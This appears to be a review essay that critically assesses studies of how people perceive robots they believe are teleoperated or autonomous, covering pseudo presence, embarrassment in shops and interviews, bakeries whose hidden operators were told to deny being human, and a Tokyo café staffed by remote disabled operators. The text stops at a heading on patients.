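*Evaluation of Impression Difference of a Domestic Mobile Manipulator* (Yamamoto, Yaguchi and colleagues, 2025) is motivated by the worry that users who talk mainly with a robot's operator may hardly notice the robot as a character of its own, and so may like it less. The article first appeared in *Advanced Robotics* in 2020, and the 2025 date is that of a copy posted online. The text refers to the World Robot Summit of October 2020 as a future event, so the participants had not encountered today's chatbots.

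The 36 participants, mostly male engineering students, asked Toyota's Human Support Robot, a wheeled machine with one arm, to fetch a pen. Each did this three times, once with each kind of control, in varying order, and knew each time which kind to expect. Everyone communicated by text chat. In the teleoperated version, the operator, "Helper C", greeted the user, asked which pen they wanted and announced each step, while the robot sent no messages. In the autonomous version, the robot chatted with the user. In the shared-control version, the robot, the operator and the user all chatted, and the robot openly asked the operator for help when it could not pick up the pen.

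The three versions differed less in how the robot was controlled than participants believed. In each, the robot drove itself and the operator marked the pen for it to grasp, though in the "autonomous" version the operator did this secretly. The robot moved almost the same way in all three, so the conversation and the story participants were told account for most of any difference in ratings.

| Measure | Teleoperated | Shared control | Autonomous |
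|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly (1 to 5) | 3.17 | 3.83 | 3.97 |
| Interactive (1 to 5) | 2.89 | 3.86 | 3.83 |
| Relaxed, not anxious (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.00 | 4.06 |
| Average rank for liking the robot (1 is best) | 2.44 | 2.08 | 1.47 |
| Average rank for intelligence (1 is best) | 2.44 | 2.03 | 1.53 |
| Average rank for sense of security (1 is best) | 1.75 | 1.83 | 2.47 |

Participants found the teleoperated robot significantly less friendly than either of the others. They had little reason to call it friendly or interactive, because it had not spoken to them. Participants did not rate the operator on the same scale. They said only in which of the two versions with an operator that person seemed friendlier, and their answers split almost evenly. The result therefore supports Yamamoto and colleagues' worry that the operator can overshadow the robot, but it does not show that users disliked having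 a person involved.

In contrast, participants looking back over all three encounters felt more secure when an operator took part than when the robot seemed to act alone. This sense of security is the closest thing to trust that the experiment measured. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that people wanted a human watching over a technology that was still immature. But in ratings given straight after each encounter, participants were slightly more relaxed with the autonomous robot, so the preference may have come from thinking about operators in general rather than from unease at the time.

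Shared control scored nearly as high as autonomy on friendliness and nearly as high as teleoperation on security, so Yamamoto and colleagues recommend it. In their version, the robot asked for help aloud, so the user knew exactly when a person was taking over its arm. However, the script was simple and the object was a pen, and people may feel differently when an operator takes over a robot that is helping them out of bed.

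### The same operator under two descriptions

People also speak to a robot differently depending on who they think is listening. In *Differences in Interaction Patterns and Perception for Teleoperated and Autonomous Humanoid Robots* (2017), Bennett, Williams and colleagues had 33 students and university employees teach a room layout to a human and to a humanoid robot. Participants arranged boxes and towers in a miniature room and then explained how to copy the arrangement at full size. Seventeen believed that the robot was autonomous and 16 that a person was operating it. An operator in a motion-copying suit and a virtual-reality headset actually controlled it for both groups, so the robot was equally competent and only participants' beliefs about who controlled it differed, as in the Robot House experiment with Pepper.

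The study measured politeness by the use of indirect requests, such as "Can you move the box?" instead of "Move the box". These made up a similar share of instructions to humans and to both versions of the robot. The groups may have differed in how many people used them at all, but the pattern fell just short of significance (p = 0.053). In the "autonomous" group, 12 of 17 people made at least one indirect request to the human, but five did so to the robot. In the "teleoperated" group, eight of 16 did so to the human and nine to the robot.

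The number of words differed much more. People used an average of 205 words to instruct the robot when they believed a person was operating it, and 73 when they believed it was autonomous. With the human learner, they used about 102 and 87 words respectively, so people who believed the robot had an operator talked to it about twice as much as to the human learner. They also thought the robot followed their gaze more closely.

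Participants did not rate the "teleoperated" robot as better at understanding instructions than the "autonomous" one, and they rated both below the human learner. Bennett and colleagues worry that people may look down on the operator as well as the machine. One participant told the "teleoperated" robot to turn by exact degrees and to push a box for fractions of a second, then gave the human learner the same kind of instructions.

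People could have used the extra words out of courtesy towards a listener or because they doubted that an operator could follow the instructions through a robot. A few very talkative people may also account for much of the difference, since the standard deviation in the "teleoperated" group was 182 words, nearly as large as the average.

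## How a remote person is sensed through a robot, and when that is unwelcome

Bennett and colleagues' participants could see only a robot, but they gave it much longer instructions when they believed a person was operating it, apparently because they had a human listener in mind. A group at Osaka University has studied what gives users the impression that a person is present, and whether it lasts after software takes over from the operator. Users do not always welcome this impression, since a person who can listen can also form an opinion.

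### Six ways of talking to one person

In *Physical embodiment can produce robot operator's pseudo presence*, Tanaka, Nakanishi and Ishiguro (2015) had 36 undergraduates talk to the same experimenter in six ways: face to face, by live video, through a robot that copied his movements, through an on-screen avatar that did the same, through the same robot standing still, and by voice alone. Each time, the student explained what was wrong with a gadget, such as an e-book reader or a robot vacuum cleaner, and how to improve it. The experimenter nodded and murmured agreement.

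The robot, Telenoid, has a humanlike face of no particular age or gender. Face-tracking software sent it the experimenter's head and lip movements 30 times a second, so it moved as he did, but it did not have his face. The team dressed it in the same grey shirt as the experimenter and matched the apparent size of the head across the set-ups.

Afterwards, the students rated on a nine-point scale how strongly they had felt that they were talking to him in the same room. Tanaka and colleagues call this feeling social telepresence. Despite the name, it is a feeling the user has, and it is close to social presence.

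The moving robot scored clearly higher than the avatar, so a physical body seems to help. Five students said the experimenter seemed to be in front of them when the robot moved. The body helped little when the robot stayed still. The still robot did not score significantly higher than voice alone (p = 0.086), and three students said the two were alike because they could see no reaction.

The Telenoid robot scored about the same as live video on average, and 20 of the 36 students gave video the higher score. Tanaka and colleagues think that the robot gained about as much from its body as it lost by hiding the experimenter's appearance. An earlier experiment by Sakamoto and others had found more presence with a robot than with video, but that robot was built to look like a particular person, and the video showed only a head. Telenoid's looks may also have lowered its scores. *Robot Conferencing*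 (Tanaka, Nakanishi and Ishiguro, 2016), a Japanese article on the same experiment, reports that 16 students found the robot odd to look at. Seven of them wanted it more abstract and six wanted it more lifelike.

In pilot sessions, some participants suspected that the experimenter was watching them even when the set-up needed no camera, and others suspected that the robot and the avatar were moving by themselves. To address both doubts, the team showed each student on a small screen what the experimenter would see and let them check that the robot copied the experimenter's face. People who meet a robot in a shop or a hospital rarely get such a demonstration.

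### Sensing an operator who was never there

When a robot hides its operator's appearance, users also cannot see whether it has an operator. Tanaka and colleagues thought this could be useful, because a robot through which a user had once talked to a person might later evoke that person while running on its own. They call this pseudo presence.

Sixteen other undergraduates took part in the test. The experimenters told eight of them that they would talk first with a remote partner and then with an autonomous system. The other eight had only the "autonomous" conversations. Everyone talked to both Telenoid and a loudspeaker with no robot. A member of the research group had greeted the students beforehand, so they knew who the partner was supposed to be. Afterwards, they rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they had felt, during the "autonomous" conversations, that the partner was in the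 room listening.

With the robot, students who had already talked to the "remote partner" gave significantly higher ratings than students who had not. The earlier conversation made no significant difference with the loudspeaker alone. Tanaka and colleagues conclude that a moving body reminds people of the person they met through it.

But nobody had been listening in the earlier conversations either. Software ran the robot because, with a live partner, the quality of the conversation would have varied from student to student. Once a student had spoken for more than two seconds and then paused for 0.6 seconds, the robot nodded and played a recorded murmur of agreement. It picked at random from three nods and two recordings, since pilot participants had noticed the repetition when it had only one of each. In a yes-or-no check, all eight students said a remote partner had listened to them. Believing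 they had a partner was enough to produce the feeling later on.

None of the eight remarked that the two conversations with the robot were alike. When asked to explain their ratings, almost all wrote about whether the nods came at the right moment. Tanaka and colleagues infer that the earlier conversation influenced them without their noticing. That is plausible, though people often leave things they noticed out of written comments.

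The statistics don't fully support the conclusion. The robot result (t = 2.575 with 14 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02 and a very large difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. Even if the earlier conversation had raised the loudspeaker ratings by a full standard deviation, an experiment with groups of eight would have missed the effect more than half the time.

The claim that the effect needs a body therefore depends on showing that the robot and the loudspeaker differed, which Tanaka and colleagues did not test directly. A significant result for one and a non-significant result for the other do not show that the two differ significantly. Assuming that ratings were equally spread, the two published test statistics imply a p-value for the difference of about 0.2 if a student's two ratings were unrelated and about 0.08 if they were moderately correlated (0.5).

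The eight students with the earlier conversation had also spoken to Telenoid twice, while the others had spoken to it only once, and familiarity alone might make a robot seem more attentive. Tanaka and colleagues reply that extra practice did not raise the loudspeaker ratings, but this argument relies on the same weak null result. The single question is also ambiguous, because students who had never talked to a remote partner may have taken "the conversation partner" to mean the robot.

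### A real operator can spoil the effect

*Remembrance of the remote conversation experience by the automatic nodding of the telepresence robot* (Uno, Tanaka and Nakanishi, 2014), a smaller Japanese report from the same laboratory, examines familiarity. Thirty students, in three groups of ten, each talked to Telenoid twice, the second time always with the automatic system. In the first conversation, one group met the robot as an autonomous machine, another believed a remote person was nodding through it when software was doing so, and the third talked to a remote experimenter. The experimenter gave richer responses than the software, saying "I see" as well as "yes" and repeating parts of what the student had said.

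The students then rated how much the robot had seemed to nod automatically and how much it had seemed to pass on a person's nods. The group that had believed in a fake remote partner leaned significantly further towards "a person" than the group that had met only an autonomous robot (p = 0.013 after correction for multiple comparisons). Both groups had talked to the robot equally often, so familiarity does not explain the difference. The fake-partner group had also seen a webcam during the earlier conversation, which may have strengthened the impression of a person. The experimenters had added it to make the story credible.

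Uno and colleagues had expected the real experimenter to leave the strongest impression, but that group did not differ significantly from either of the others. Seven of its ten members gave scores that did not favour "a person", and four of the seven mentioned the difference from the earlier conversation. The listener in that conversation had said "I see", so a robot that could only say "yes" was disappointing. Ten people per group are too few to conclude that a real operator is worse than a pretended one, but the comments make this disappointment a credible explanation for the result.

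In *Blurring Autonomous and Teleoperated Produces the Feeling of Talking with a Robot's Operator*, Tanaka, Yamashita and colleagues (2016) found that people had a weaker sense of an operator when the earlier and later conversations differed in quality. Having software pose as the operator from the start avoided this difference. A related conference paper, *Teleoperated or autonomous?* (2016), presents this as a way to give an autonomous robot a human presence at "virtually no cost", because the designer only has to shape what people believe about the robot, whereas other methods need expensive equipment and complicated mechanisms.

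The difference in quality between the operator and the software matters for robots that switch between the two. The birdhouse builders in Tian and colleagues' study noticed when software interrupted them or pulled the arm back too early. Someone who had worked with the operator first would probably have noticed sooner. Pseudo presence is therefore more likely where the robot does something simple, such as nodding, than where a user can compare the operator's skill with the software's. Better software narrows the gap, and language models can now handle much more complex behavior than nodding.

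Tanaka and colleagues had practical uses in mind. A caregiver could talk through a robot to someone who lives alone, and the person might still feel the caregiver's company after the robot switched to running by itself. Students who had greeted a teacher through a robot might pay more attention to a recorded lecture. Neither use requires deception, because the earlier contact could be real and the user could know about the switch. Students in the experiment reported feeling the partner's presence even though they had been told that the robot was autonomous and checks found that they believed it.

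### A partner who makes people nervous

The team expected that a stronger sense of a partner would help people talk more smoothly. To test this, they took recordings of the six kinds of conversation from the 26 students who had spoken for at least a minute every time, and counted the pauses in the middle 200 syllables of each speech. Contrary to this prediction, students paused more often when they spoke to the moving robot than to the avatar, and more often face to face than by video.

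In interviews, 16 of the 36 students mentioned feeling nervous. Fifteen had felt nervous face to face, five had with the moving robot, and two had with the video or the avatar. Nobody mentioned feeling nervous with the still robot or the voice call. Tanaka and colleagues suspect social anxiety, which earlier studies have linked to more pauses in speech.

The evidence that the robot made people nervous is only suggestive. The differences in how often students paused have p-values of about 0.01, but pauses are an indirect sign of nervousness, and only five people said the robot had made them nervous. The test of whether a body mattered more in some set-ups than in others was not quite significant (p = 0.062). The experimenter was also a stranger, and Tanaka and colleagues note that people might not be nervous at all with a friend. They suggest that such robots could suit interviews and lectures,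 where a little tension is useful.

### Interviews by robot

Sensing a remote person through a robot may be unwelcome in an interview, because an interviewer's job is to judge. In *The autonomy levels and the human intervention levels of robots* (2014), Choi, Kim and Kwak had 36 people answer questions from autonomous or teleoperated robot interviewers. Participants felt more social presence with the teleoperated interviewers and rated the autonomous ones as more intelligent. The same researchers studied embarrassment in *Are you embarrassed?* (2014), a two-page paper. Lee, Choi and Kwak (2015), two of whom worked on that paper, report that its participants felt more embarrassed with the interviewer that connected them to a remote person.

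It is hard to judge how reliable the results on intelligence and presence are, because Choi and colleagues describe the design inconsistently. They call the experiment within-participants, which would mean that everyone met both kinds of robot, but they also write that people met one kind or the other. If everyone met both, they could have guessed what the researchers expected. If each person met only one, the experiment had 18 people per group and could reliably detect only differences of nearly a full standard deviation.

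When a robot passes on someone else's questions, people credit that person for them and the robot seems less clever, as it did to the students who asked for a pen in Yamamoto and colleagues' study. But people do not necessarily think better of the operator. Fox Tree, Herring and colleagues (2023) had the same experimenter hold mock interviews in person and through a robot, and participants found the interviewer more likable, capable and intelligent in person.

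Lee and colleagues asked whether sensing a person through a robot also makes the robot's advice more persuasive. Thirty Koreans aged 19 to 35 looked at three slightly altered versions of a dot painting by Damien Hirst, each for seven seconds. An appraiser then chose the version that had more than 1,136 dots and the one that would work best in a psychotherapy session. The appraiser was a human for ten participants, an "autonomous" robot for another ten, and a telepresence robot carrying a woman's live voice for the remaining ten. A hidden person controlled both robots.

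| Average rating | "Autonomous" robot | Telepresence robot | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social presence | 3.46 | 4.01 | 5.59 |
| Would follow advice on counting dots | 5.90 | 5.20 | 4.80 |
| Would follow advice on psychotherapy | 4.30 | 4.60 | 5.10 |

People preferred a machine for counting and a human for a psychotherapy question about feelings, and the telepresence robot came between the two on both. Lee and colleagues conclude that designers should match the degree of human involvement to the task. The statistics support an overall difference in pattern between the three appraisers, but the evidence for a difference between the two robots is much weaker. With ten people in each group, the gap between the robots on counting has a p-value of about 0.14, and the gap on psychotherapy is well within chance. The "autonomous" robot also spoke in a synthetic voice, which may account for part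 of its lower presence.

Another interview experiment found less cause for concern. In *The psychological effects of a teleoperated communication robot on interview practice*, Komatsu, Takeuchi and colleagues (2022) had people rehearse for job interviews with a robot that they believed was either autonomous or operated by a person. The belief had little effect on how nervous they were, but practice felt closest to practice with a human when they believed a person was operating the robot. Komatsu and colleagues wanted to restore some of the tension of being watched, because people who rehearse alone find it hard to concentrate. Their participants therefore had a reason to want a listener, whereas Choi and colleagues' participants were facing an interviewer, and people may react differently to someone who is helping them prepare than to someone who is assessing them.

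### Buying something embarrassing

Experiments on shopping explain more clearly why sensing a person through a robot can be unwelcome. Holthöwer and van Doorn (2022), in *Robots do not judge*, start from the theory that embarrassment comes from the fear that others will think badly of us. A robot should reduce embarrassment if people believe it cannot think badly of them.

In a laboratory experiment, 98 students had to collect a free product from one of two rooms and say aloud which product they had come for. A robot served in one room and a student assistant in the other, both using the same words and a deliberately flat voice. Of the students who had to collect whichever item embarrassed them most out of haemorrhoid cream, a sex toy and a chlamydia test, 75% chose the robot, compared with 32% of those collecting a harmless item such as hand cream. These choices are better evidence than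 a questionnaire because the students had to act on them. However, the student assistant was from their own university, so they might have met again.

Holthöwer and van Doorn then asked 407 people to imagine collecting antibiotics from a pharmacy, half for a sexually transmitted disease and half for an ear infection. A photograph showed either a human behind the counter or Pepper, the wheeled humanoid from the Robot House. All ratings were on seven-point scales.

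| Average rating | Pepper | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Felt judged (sexually transmitted disease) | 2.77 | 4.10 |
| Felt judged (ear infection) | 2.21 | 2.10 |
| Would get the medicine there (sexually transmitted disease) | 5.48 | 5.15 |
| Would get the medicine there (ear infection) | 5.24 | 5.94 |

When the illness was embarrassing, people felt much less judged with Pepper than with the human, but they were only a third of a point more willing to use the pharmacy. For an ear infection, they clearly preferred the human. The robot's advantage is therefore limited to situations where people fear being judged, and it affects their feelings more than their intentions.

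In a field test on Facebook, an advertisement for advice on obesity drew more clicks when it showed a robot adviser than when it showed a human (1.26% against 0.74% of views). The robot also did better in a similar advertisement about fitness, but the difference was not significant (0.93% against 0.73%). A rough calculation from the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.4 for the difference between the two gaps. The clicks show that people were curious about a robot adviser, but they are weak evidence that embarrassment was the reason.

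All of these experiments compare a robot with human staff. Holthöwer and van Doorn define service robots as highly autonomous, and none of their experiments included a robot with a person behind it, so they cannot show whether customers would feel judged by an operator. They do show that a robot can lose its advantage by seeming more like a person, even without an operator. People had a stronger sense of a social being with a highly humanlike robot than with a machine-like one, which made them feel more judged and less willing to buy the embarrassing product (5.15 against 5.56), although that chain of effects only just reached statistical significance. In a further experiment, the machine-like robot scored 6.03 for an embarrassing product, a human 5.75 and the humanlike robot 5.58.

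Holthöwer and van Doorn cite research by Pitardi and others, who found that people are less embarrassed in front of a robot because they think it is less able to form opinions and act on them. An operator can do both, so if the pharmacy told customers that a pharmacist was listening through Pepper, much of the relief would presumably disappear. Not telling them would preserve the relief but deceive them. Customers who knew about the pharmacist might still be less embarrassed than with staff in the room, because a distant stranger they cannot see is less of a threat than a cashier they meet every week, but none of these studies tested that.

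### Help and judgement from the same person

People can find a remote operator comforting in some situations and intrusive in others. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Dole and others on a rescue scenario, in which people felt safer with a teleoperated robot than with an autonomous one. They also cite a group discussion by Weiss and others, in which participants felt more secure with a remote person in control even though they expected the autonomous robot to make fewer mistakes. Someone trapped under rubble wants a person at the controls and has little reason to care what that person thinks of them. The students who felt more secure when an operator helped to fetch a pen also had nothing to be embarrassed about.

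A remote operator becomes unwelcome when the user has something to hide or has to perform well. A patient buying medicine for a sexually transmitted disease does not need the cashier's understanding, and an interview candidate knows that the operator is judging them. These operators can notice, understand and respond just as the rescuer can, but here the user would rather not be noticed.

In Yamaoka and colleagues' experiment, the participants who sensed a person behind the humanoid enjoyed it less when they heard that someone was operating it. This may be because many people find it awkward to touch a stranger or make eye contact with one, and only these participants felt that a stranger was there.

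Pseudo presence can probably also be either welcome or unwelcome. If a robot that runs by itself still evokes the caregiver who spoke through it that morning, it may ease a resident's loneliness in the evening, but it may also make the resident reluctant to undress in front of it. Tanaka and colleagues asked their students how strongly they felt the partner's presence, but not whether they liked it.

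## Remote staff in shops and cafés

Businesses that serve customers through a teleoperated robot must decide whether to tell them about the operator. Some ask operators to pretend to be software, expecting customers to enjoy the service more. Others show the operator's name and face on the robot's chest. Operators may also want customers to know who served them.

### Operators who play the robot

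Baba and colleagues (2020), in *Teleoperated Robot Acting Autonomous for Better Customer Satisfaction*, had operators serve visitors to a summer festival through robots while pretending the robots were autonomous. Most earlier services had told customers about the operator, and the team wanted to know whether customers would accept a robot whose operator was hidden.

In *The Value of Interaction in Terms of Commercial Service Robots*, a conference keynote, Jun Baba of the Japanese internet advertising company CyberAgent argued that a robot is valuable to a business when it leads customers to do something they otherwise would not, such as buy a product (Baba, 2020). Persuasive talk is hard for robots and also for people, so companies have to train their staff to sell. A hidden operator could provide the conversation while the robot's appearance makes customers receptive.

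Baba reports that many visitors were satisfied, enjoyed the talk and intended to use the service again. Those who did not realise that a person was operating the robot rated the service higher than those who did. Baba and colleagues argue that telling customers about an operator has disadvantages. As an example of one, the keynote cites an experiment by Lucas and others in which people were more willing to disclose things to a computer-generated character when they thought it was a computer than when they thought it was a person's avatar.

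The gap between the two groups of visitors is weak evidence for hiding the operator, because nobody assigned visitors to notice or not to notice. A slow or awkward reply could have made a visitor both suspicious and dissatisfied. Some visitors may have resented being fooled, which a service would avoid by mentioning the operator from the start. The Robot House experiment did assign people to one story or the other, and the story made little reliable difference to trust.

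Baba's laboratory, which CyberAgent runs jointly with Osaka University, later tried teleoperated robots in a nursery school, a supermarket and an amusement park. According to *Human beings can be free from limitations of their bodies and space*, an account by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), over 70% of amusement park visitors rated the service positively. In the supermarket, the proportion of people who stopped rose by 139%, but they did not buy more. JST warns that the trials did not compare the robots with face-to-face staff, so the high ratings may be partly due to novelty.

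### Selling bread in a child's voice

The same laboratory also hid operators from bakery customers. For *Service Robots in a Bakery Shop* (2022), Song, Baba and colleagues put two Sota robots, humanoids about 30 centimetres tall, in an Osaka bakery in July 2021. A student from a drama club greeted passersby through the robot at the entrance, and a voice actor recommended bread through the one inside. Software altered the operators' voices to suit the robots' childlike looks, and the team told the operators not to admit to being human if a customer asked. A notice board announced the experiment and the video recording, and people could have themselves removed from the video.

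The robots worked for eight days, from Thursday to Sunday in two successive weeks, and the team hid them for the three days in between. Compared with two weeks earlier, sales were 19% higher on the robot days and about 1% lower on the other days. The number of customers hardly changed, but spending per customer was 20% higher on robot days and 3% higher on the others. The comparison covers only a few days, but the amount of unsold bread supports it. About three of the recommended breads were left at closing time on robot days, against more than seven on the other days, while the number left of the bakery's other breads did not differ.

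Describing a bread in detail had no reliable effect on purchases. Asking the customer to look at a particular bread or put it on their tray had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.04), but Song and colleagues tested 19 factors, so about one would be expected to reach that level by chance. If the effect is real, customers were following a trained performer's instructions while believing they came from a machine. Outside, 3% of the 12,461 passersby recorded on video stopped. More than half of those who stopped spoke to the robot, mostly about something other than bread.

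### When the clerks talk to the robot

*Influence of collaborative customer service by service robots and clerks in bakery* (Okafuji, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in April 2022 that put one Sota robot in each of two bakeries, in Osaka and Kyoto, for 15 days. Four voice actors took turns operating the robots, speaking like small children. They were also instructed never to admit to being human. The researchers used operators because they thought an autonomous robot would make too many errors for a fair test, and hid them because they thought customers who knew would judge the operator instead of the robot. The clerks knew about the operators and had to keep this from customers. The paper's 2022 preprint mentions a notice board that told customers about the experiment and the filming.

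In one bakery, the clerks served customers as usual and spoke to the robot only to tell it when fresh bread came out. In the other, they worked with it. When the robot recommended the salt bread, the clerk repeated the recommendation. When it announced that customers had arrived, the clerk thanked it and welcomed them. The table shows the five kinds the robot recommended as a share of all loaves and buns sold.

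| | Clerks worked separately | Clerks worked with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sales, robot off | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| Share of sales, robot on | 14.5% | 8.6% |
| Relative change with robot on, first 8 days | −20.3% | +7.5% |
| Relative change with robot on, last 7 days | +8.8% | +42.2% |
| Customer questionnaires returned | 216 | 98 |

The fall in the first shop was not statistically significant, but the rise in the second was. A rough calculation from the published counts gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference between the two shops. The calculation treats every loaf as a separate decision, but customers often buy several at once, so the real evidence is weaker. The robots also ran only from 10 am to 2 pm and from 3 pm to 5 pm. People buying breakfast may choose different bread from people buying lunch, and Okafuji and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule this out.

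Customers rated the robot higher on all seven qualities, including trustworthiness, in the bakery where the clerks worked with it. They were also more satisfied with the shop and more eager to return. But that bakery sold more than twice as much bread as the other and collected fewer than half as many questionnaires, so its answers may overrepresent customers who liked the robot. The difference in behaviour is harder to dismiss. Based on the article's trend lines, about 36% of customers interacted with the robot in the bakery where the clerks worked with it, against about 18% in the other.

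Okafuji and colleagues attribute the improvement to social influence, with customers accepting the robot because they saw that the staff did. However, the clerks knew they were talking to a person, so customers were partly mistaking ease with a colleague for ease with a machine. Clerks might not chat as readily with an autonomous robot. Operators who worked with the clerks also reported more motivation and a stronger sense of belonging, without a significantly heavier workload.

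### Robots that applaud a robot

Other robots can also make a teleoperated robot look accepted. Suemitsu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Designing robot-to-robot interaction*, tried this at an "Avatar Festival" in an Osaka shopping complex. They dressed a teleoperated robot as a man in black clothes and sunglasses and placed a robot sheep on one side and a robot dog on the other. The operator did not control the animals. Whenever the operator finished speaking for more than about three seconds, one of nine recordings praised the robot with words like "Amazing!" and "Genius!".

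The team ran three versions for 90 minutes each and coded videos of 1,379 passersby. In one version the animals praised the operator's robot, in another they stayed silent while the robot talked, and in the third only the animals talked.

| People who | Animals praised the robot (479 passersby) | Animals silent (478) | Only animals talked (422) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approached the operator's robot | 19 | 3 | 4 |
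| Talked to it | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Took a flyer | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Only the difference in approaching was significant. It remained significant in a further analysis that allowed for people in the same half-hour behaving alike, but eight of the 19 people who approached did so during a single half-hour on the last day, when five of the seven conversations also took place. The version with praise may also have been the noisiest, but the team did not measure how much the robots spoke overall. Suemitsu and colleagues had hoped to raise the robot's social presence but did not ask passersby about it.

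Most shoppers glance at a teleoperated robot and walk on, so they never wonder whether a person is operating it. Even the best version drew in only 4% of passersby.

### A café that introduces its operators

The Avatar Robot Café in Tokyo advertises that people operate its robots. It began as a pop-up in 2018 and opened permanently in 2021, according to Quartz's *A robot cafe staffed by remote disabled workers*. Its founder, Kentaro Yoshifuji of the start-up Ory Laboratory, hoped to offer work to people who cannot easily leave home, including some caring for children. About 90 operators, whom the café calls pilots, now take orders, serve food and chat through robots called OriHime.

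One model, the OriHime-D, is 120 centimetres tall and carries a tray of drinks along a line on the floor. Tokyo Updates' *An Experimental Café in Nihombashi where Avatar Robots Facilitate Human Connections* describes a small screen on its chest that shows the operator's picture and nickname. Smaller OriHime robots sit on the tables. SoraNews24 (2025) followed a customer, Mariko, who paid for the most expensive of three kinds of seating, which includes full table service. Her server, Koki, was at home in Mie Prefecture, more than 300 kilometres away. People who only want to eat and watch the robots can sit in the free area.

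Customers therefore pay more for the company of an operator they know about. J-Stories reports that the café is often hard to book, especially for foreign tourists interested in Japanese robot culture. Its spokesperson, Keiko Hamaguchi, says the operators are proud of their work and their job title. But these customers sought out a café built around the person behind the robot, so their behavior is weak evidence of how people react when they meet a remotely operated robot by accident while buying lunch.

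### OriHime at the burger counter

OriHime operators also work remotely at a Mos Burger restaurant in Tokyo's Harajuku district, where most customers come for the food. The robot stands beside the pick-up counter, and its operator calls customers to collect their orders. Hatada, Takeuchi and colleagues (2025) read 1,187 daily reports by 12 operators, watched the counter for four hours, and interviewed nine operators and three of the restaurant's staff.

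In the four hours, only two or three customers spoke to OriHime without prompting. Some stared at it, and others left without answering its greeting. Because the video lagged, the robot sometimes waved goodbye after a customer had already gone. Operators said customers had called it scary or creepy. One operator described customers who approached nervously and left smiling and waving, and said people's attitudes change when they understand that OriHime is not an AI.

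Baba and colleagues found the opposite, though neither result comes from a fair comparison. The operator remembered customers who stayed long enough to learn that a person was there, and those who were put off had probably already left. The two groups also started with different impressions of the robot. Customers who already find a robot creepy may be relieved to hear about a person, while festival visitors who are enjoying a talking robot may be disappointed.

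Even here, the operator is less visible than at the café. The manual tells operators to introduce themselves as "the avatar robot OriHime", not as its pilot, and one operator took this to mean she should play the robot. Restaurant staff call every operator "OriHime-san", and operators seldom know the staff's names. Most operators did not mind this, but many felt alone at work, and some worried that they were a burden to the restaurant staff. The staff thought that they and the operators cooperated well.

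A restaurant worker said that OriHime was easier to talk to than someone in person, even though she knew a person was operating it. This is pleasant for the worker, but it comes from treating a colleague a little like a machine. Operators get much of their satisfaction from being treated as people, such as when a customer thanks them, waves back or praises their English. A less experienced operator admitted feeling down when customers did not respond.

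### Seeing staff as machines

Choi and Kim (2025), working in Hong Kong, measured this tendency directly in three experiments with a total of 487 people, reported in *Consumer Perception of Employees with Disabilities Who Use Robots*. They mainly measured mechanistic dehumanisation, or seeing someone as machine-like and emotionally distant. They also measured animalistic dehumanisation, or seeing someone as less than human, like an animal, to check whether a more general prejudice explained the results.

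In one experiment, 203 people read about a museum guide who used a wheelchair and worked in person, a guide who worked through a telepresence robot, or a guide without a disability. They were least likely to choose the guide who worked through the robot. In a second experiment, 85 people received help from a research assistant with a mobility disability, who either came in an electric wheelchair or appeared on a Temi, a wheeled robot with a screen. They were less satisfied with the remote assistant, whom they saw as more machine-like but not more animal-like.

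The third experiment, with 199 people, concerned a restaurant server with an amputated arm who served in person, through a telepresence robot, or in person with a wearable robotic arm. According to Choi and Kim's summary, the server with the robotic arm did as well as staff without a disability, but the three conditions it describes include no such staff. Choi and Kim conclude that customers object to distance, not robotics, and advise firms to prioritize wearable robots over telepresence.

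All the remote workers in the experiments had a disability, so the results cannot show whether customers react to remote workers in general or to disabled remote workers in particular. A reaction to remote workers in general seems more likely, since Fox Tree and colleagues found that people also liked an interviewer less through a robot than in person. Two of the three experiments asked people to imagine the service, but the one with live help had results in the same direction.

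A larger gap in the advice to firms is that a wearable arm is no use to someone who cannot leave home. For many of the café's operators, the alternative to a robot is no customer-facing job at all. It matters more to them whether customers see a remote worker as more of a person after learning the worker's name or talking for longer, as they do at the café. Choi and Kim did not compare different ways of presenting a remote worker. *How AI robots could make hospitality more inclusive*, from the European business school ESCP, reports a more hopeful study. Its leader, Héctor González-Jiménez, was struck by the Tokyo café and concluded that robots can help bring disabled people into service jobs.

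### Hiding the operator or naming them

The business argument for concealing the operator is that customers relax with a robot, while the operator's skill makes the conversation good. Customers may also be less embarrassed if they think no person is listening. Hearing a toy-sized robot say "I am a person" in a child's voice would spoil a performance that many of them enjoy. Operators can benefit too, since a rude remark aimed at a robot may hurt less than one aimed at them by name. Two of the burger restaurant's operators said cold reactions from customers did not much bother them.

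The first argument for telling customers about remote operators is consent. Notice boards in the bakeries mentioned an experiment and a camera, but customers still believed the robot was autonomous, so they could not decide how to behave in front of a live listener. If people tell more to what they believe is a computer than to a person, as Lucas and others found, then hiding the operator helps the shop most where customers would most want to know who is listening. In a shop, the listener is also trying to sell them something. An ethics committee approved the Osaka bakery trial, but a shop that hid its operators in ordinary business would have no such check.

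When a robot does not mention its operator, customers have to guess whether a person is controlling it. The problem is harder when a customer asks directly, because an operator who then denies being human is lying. In the second bakery trial, the clerks also had to keep the operator's presence secret.

Openness about the operator also gives the worker credit. At the Tokyo café, a picture and a nickname are enough to let customers thank someone without exposing the operator. Giving credit may become harder as operators take on more robots. JST's programme aims for one person to run more than ten robots at a time by 2030, as quickly and accurately as running one. Software would then have to handle many of the conversations that a customer might credit to the person on the screen.

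The bakery operators were told to deny being human, but there is little evidence that customers prefer concealment. Nobody has yet compared concealment with disclosure in the same shop. A bakery could do this by keeping the same operator and alternating daily between a sign saying that a person is speaking through the robot and no sign. Detecting a medium-sized difference in ratings would take about 64 customers under each policy, or 128 in all. In the 2022 trial, one bakery collected 216 questionnaires in about two weeks and the other collected 98.

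## Patients and remotely operated robots

Patients have more reason than shoppers to care whether a person is controlling a robot, and who that person is. A patient in a hospital bed may depend on the robot's operator for water, a diagnosis or an operation, and usually cannot walk away from a robot they dislike as a shopper in a bakery can.

### Seeing the operator in a mock Ebola ward

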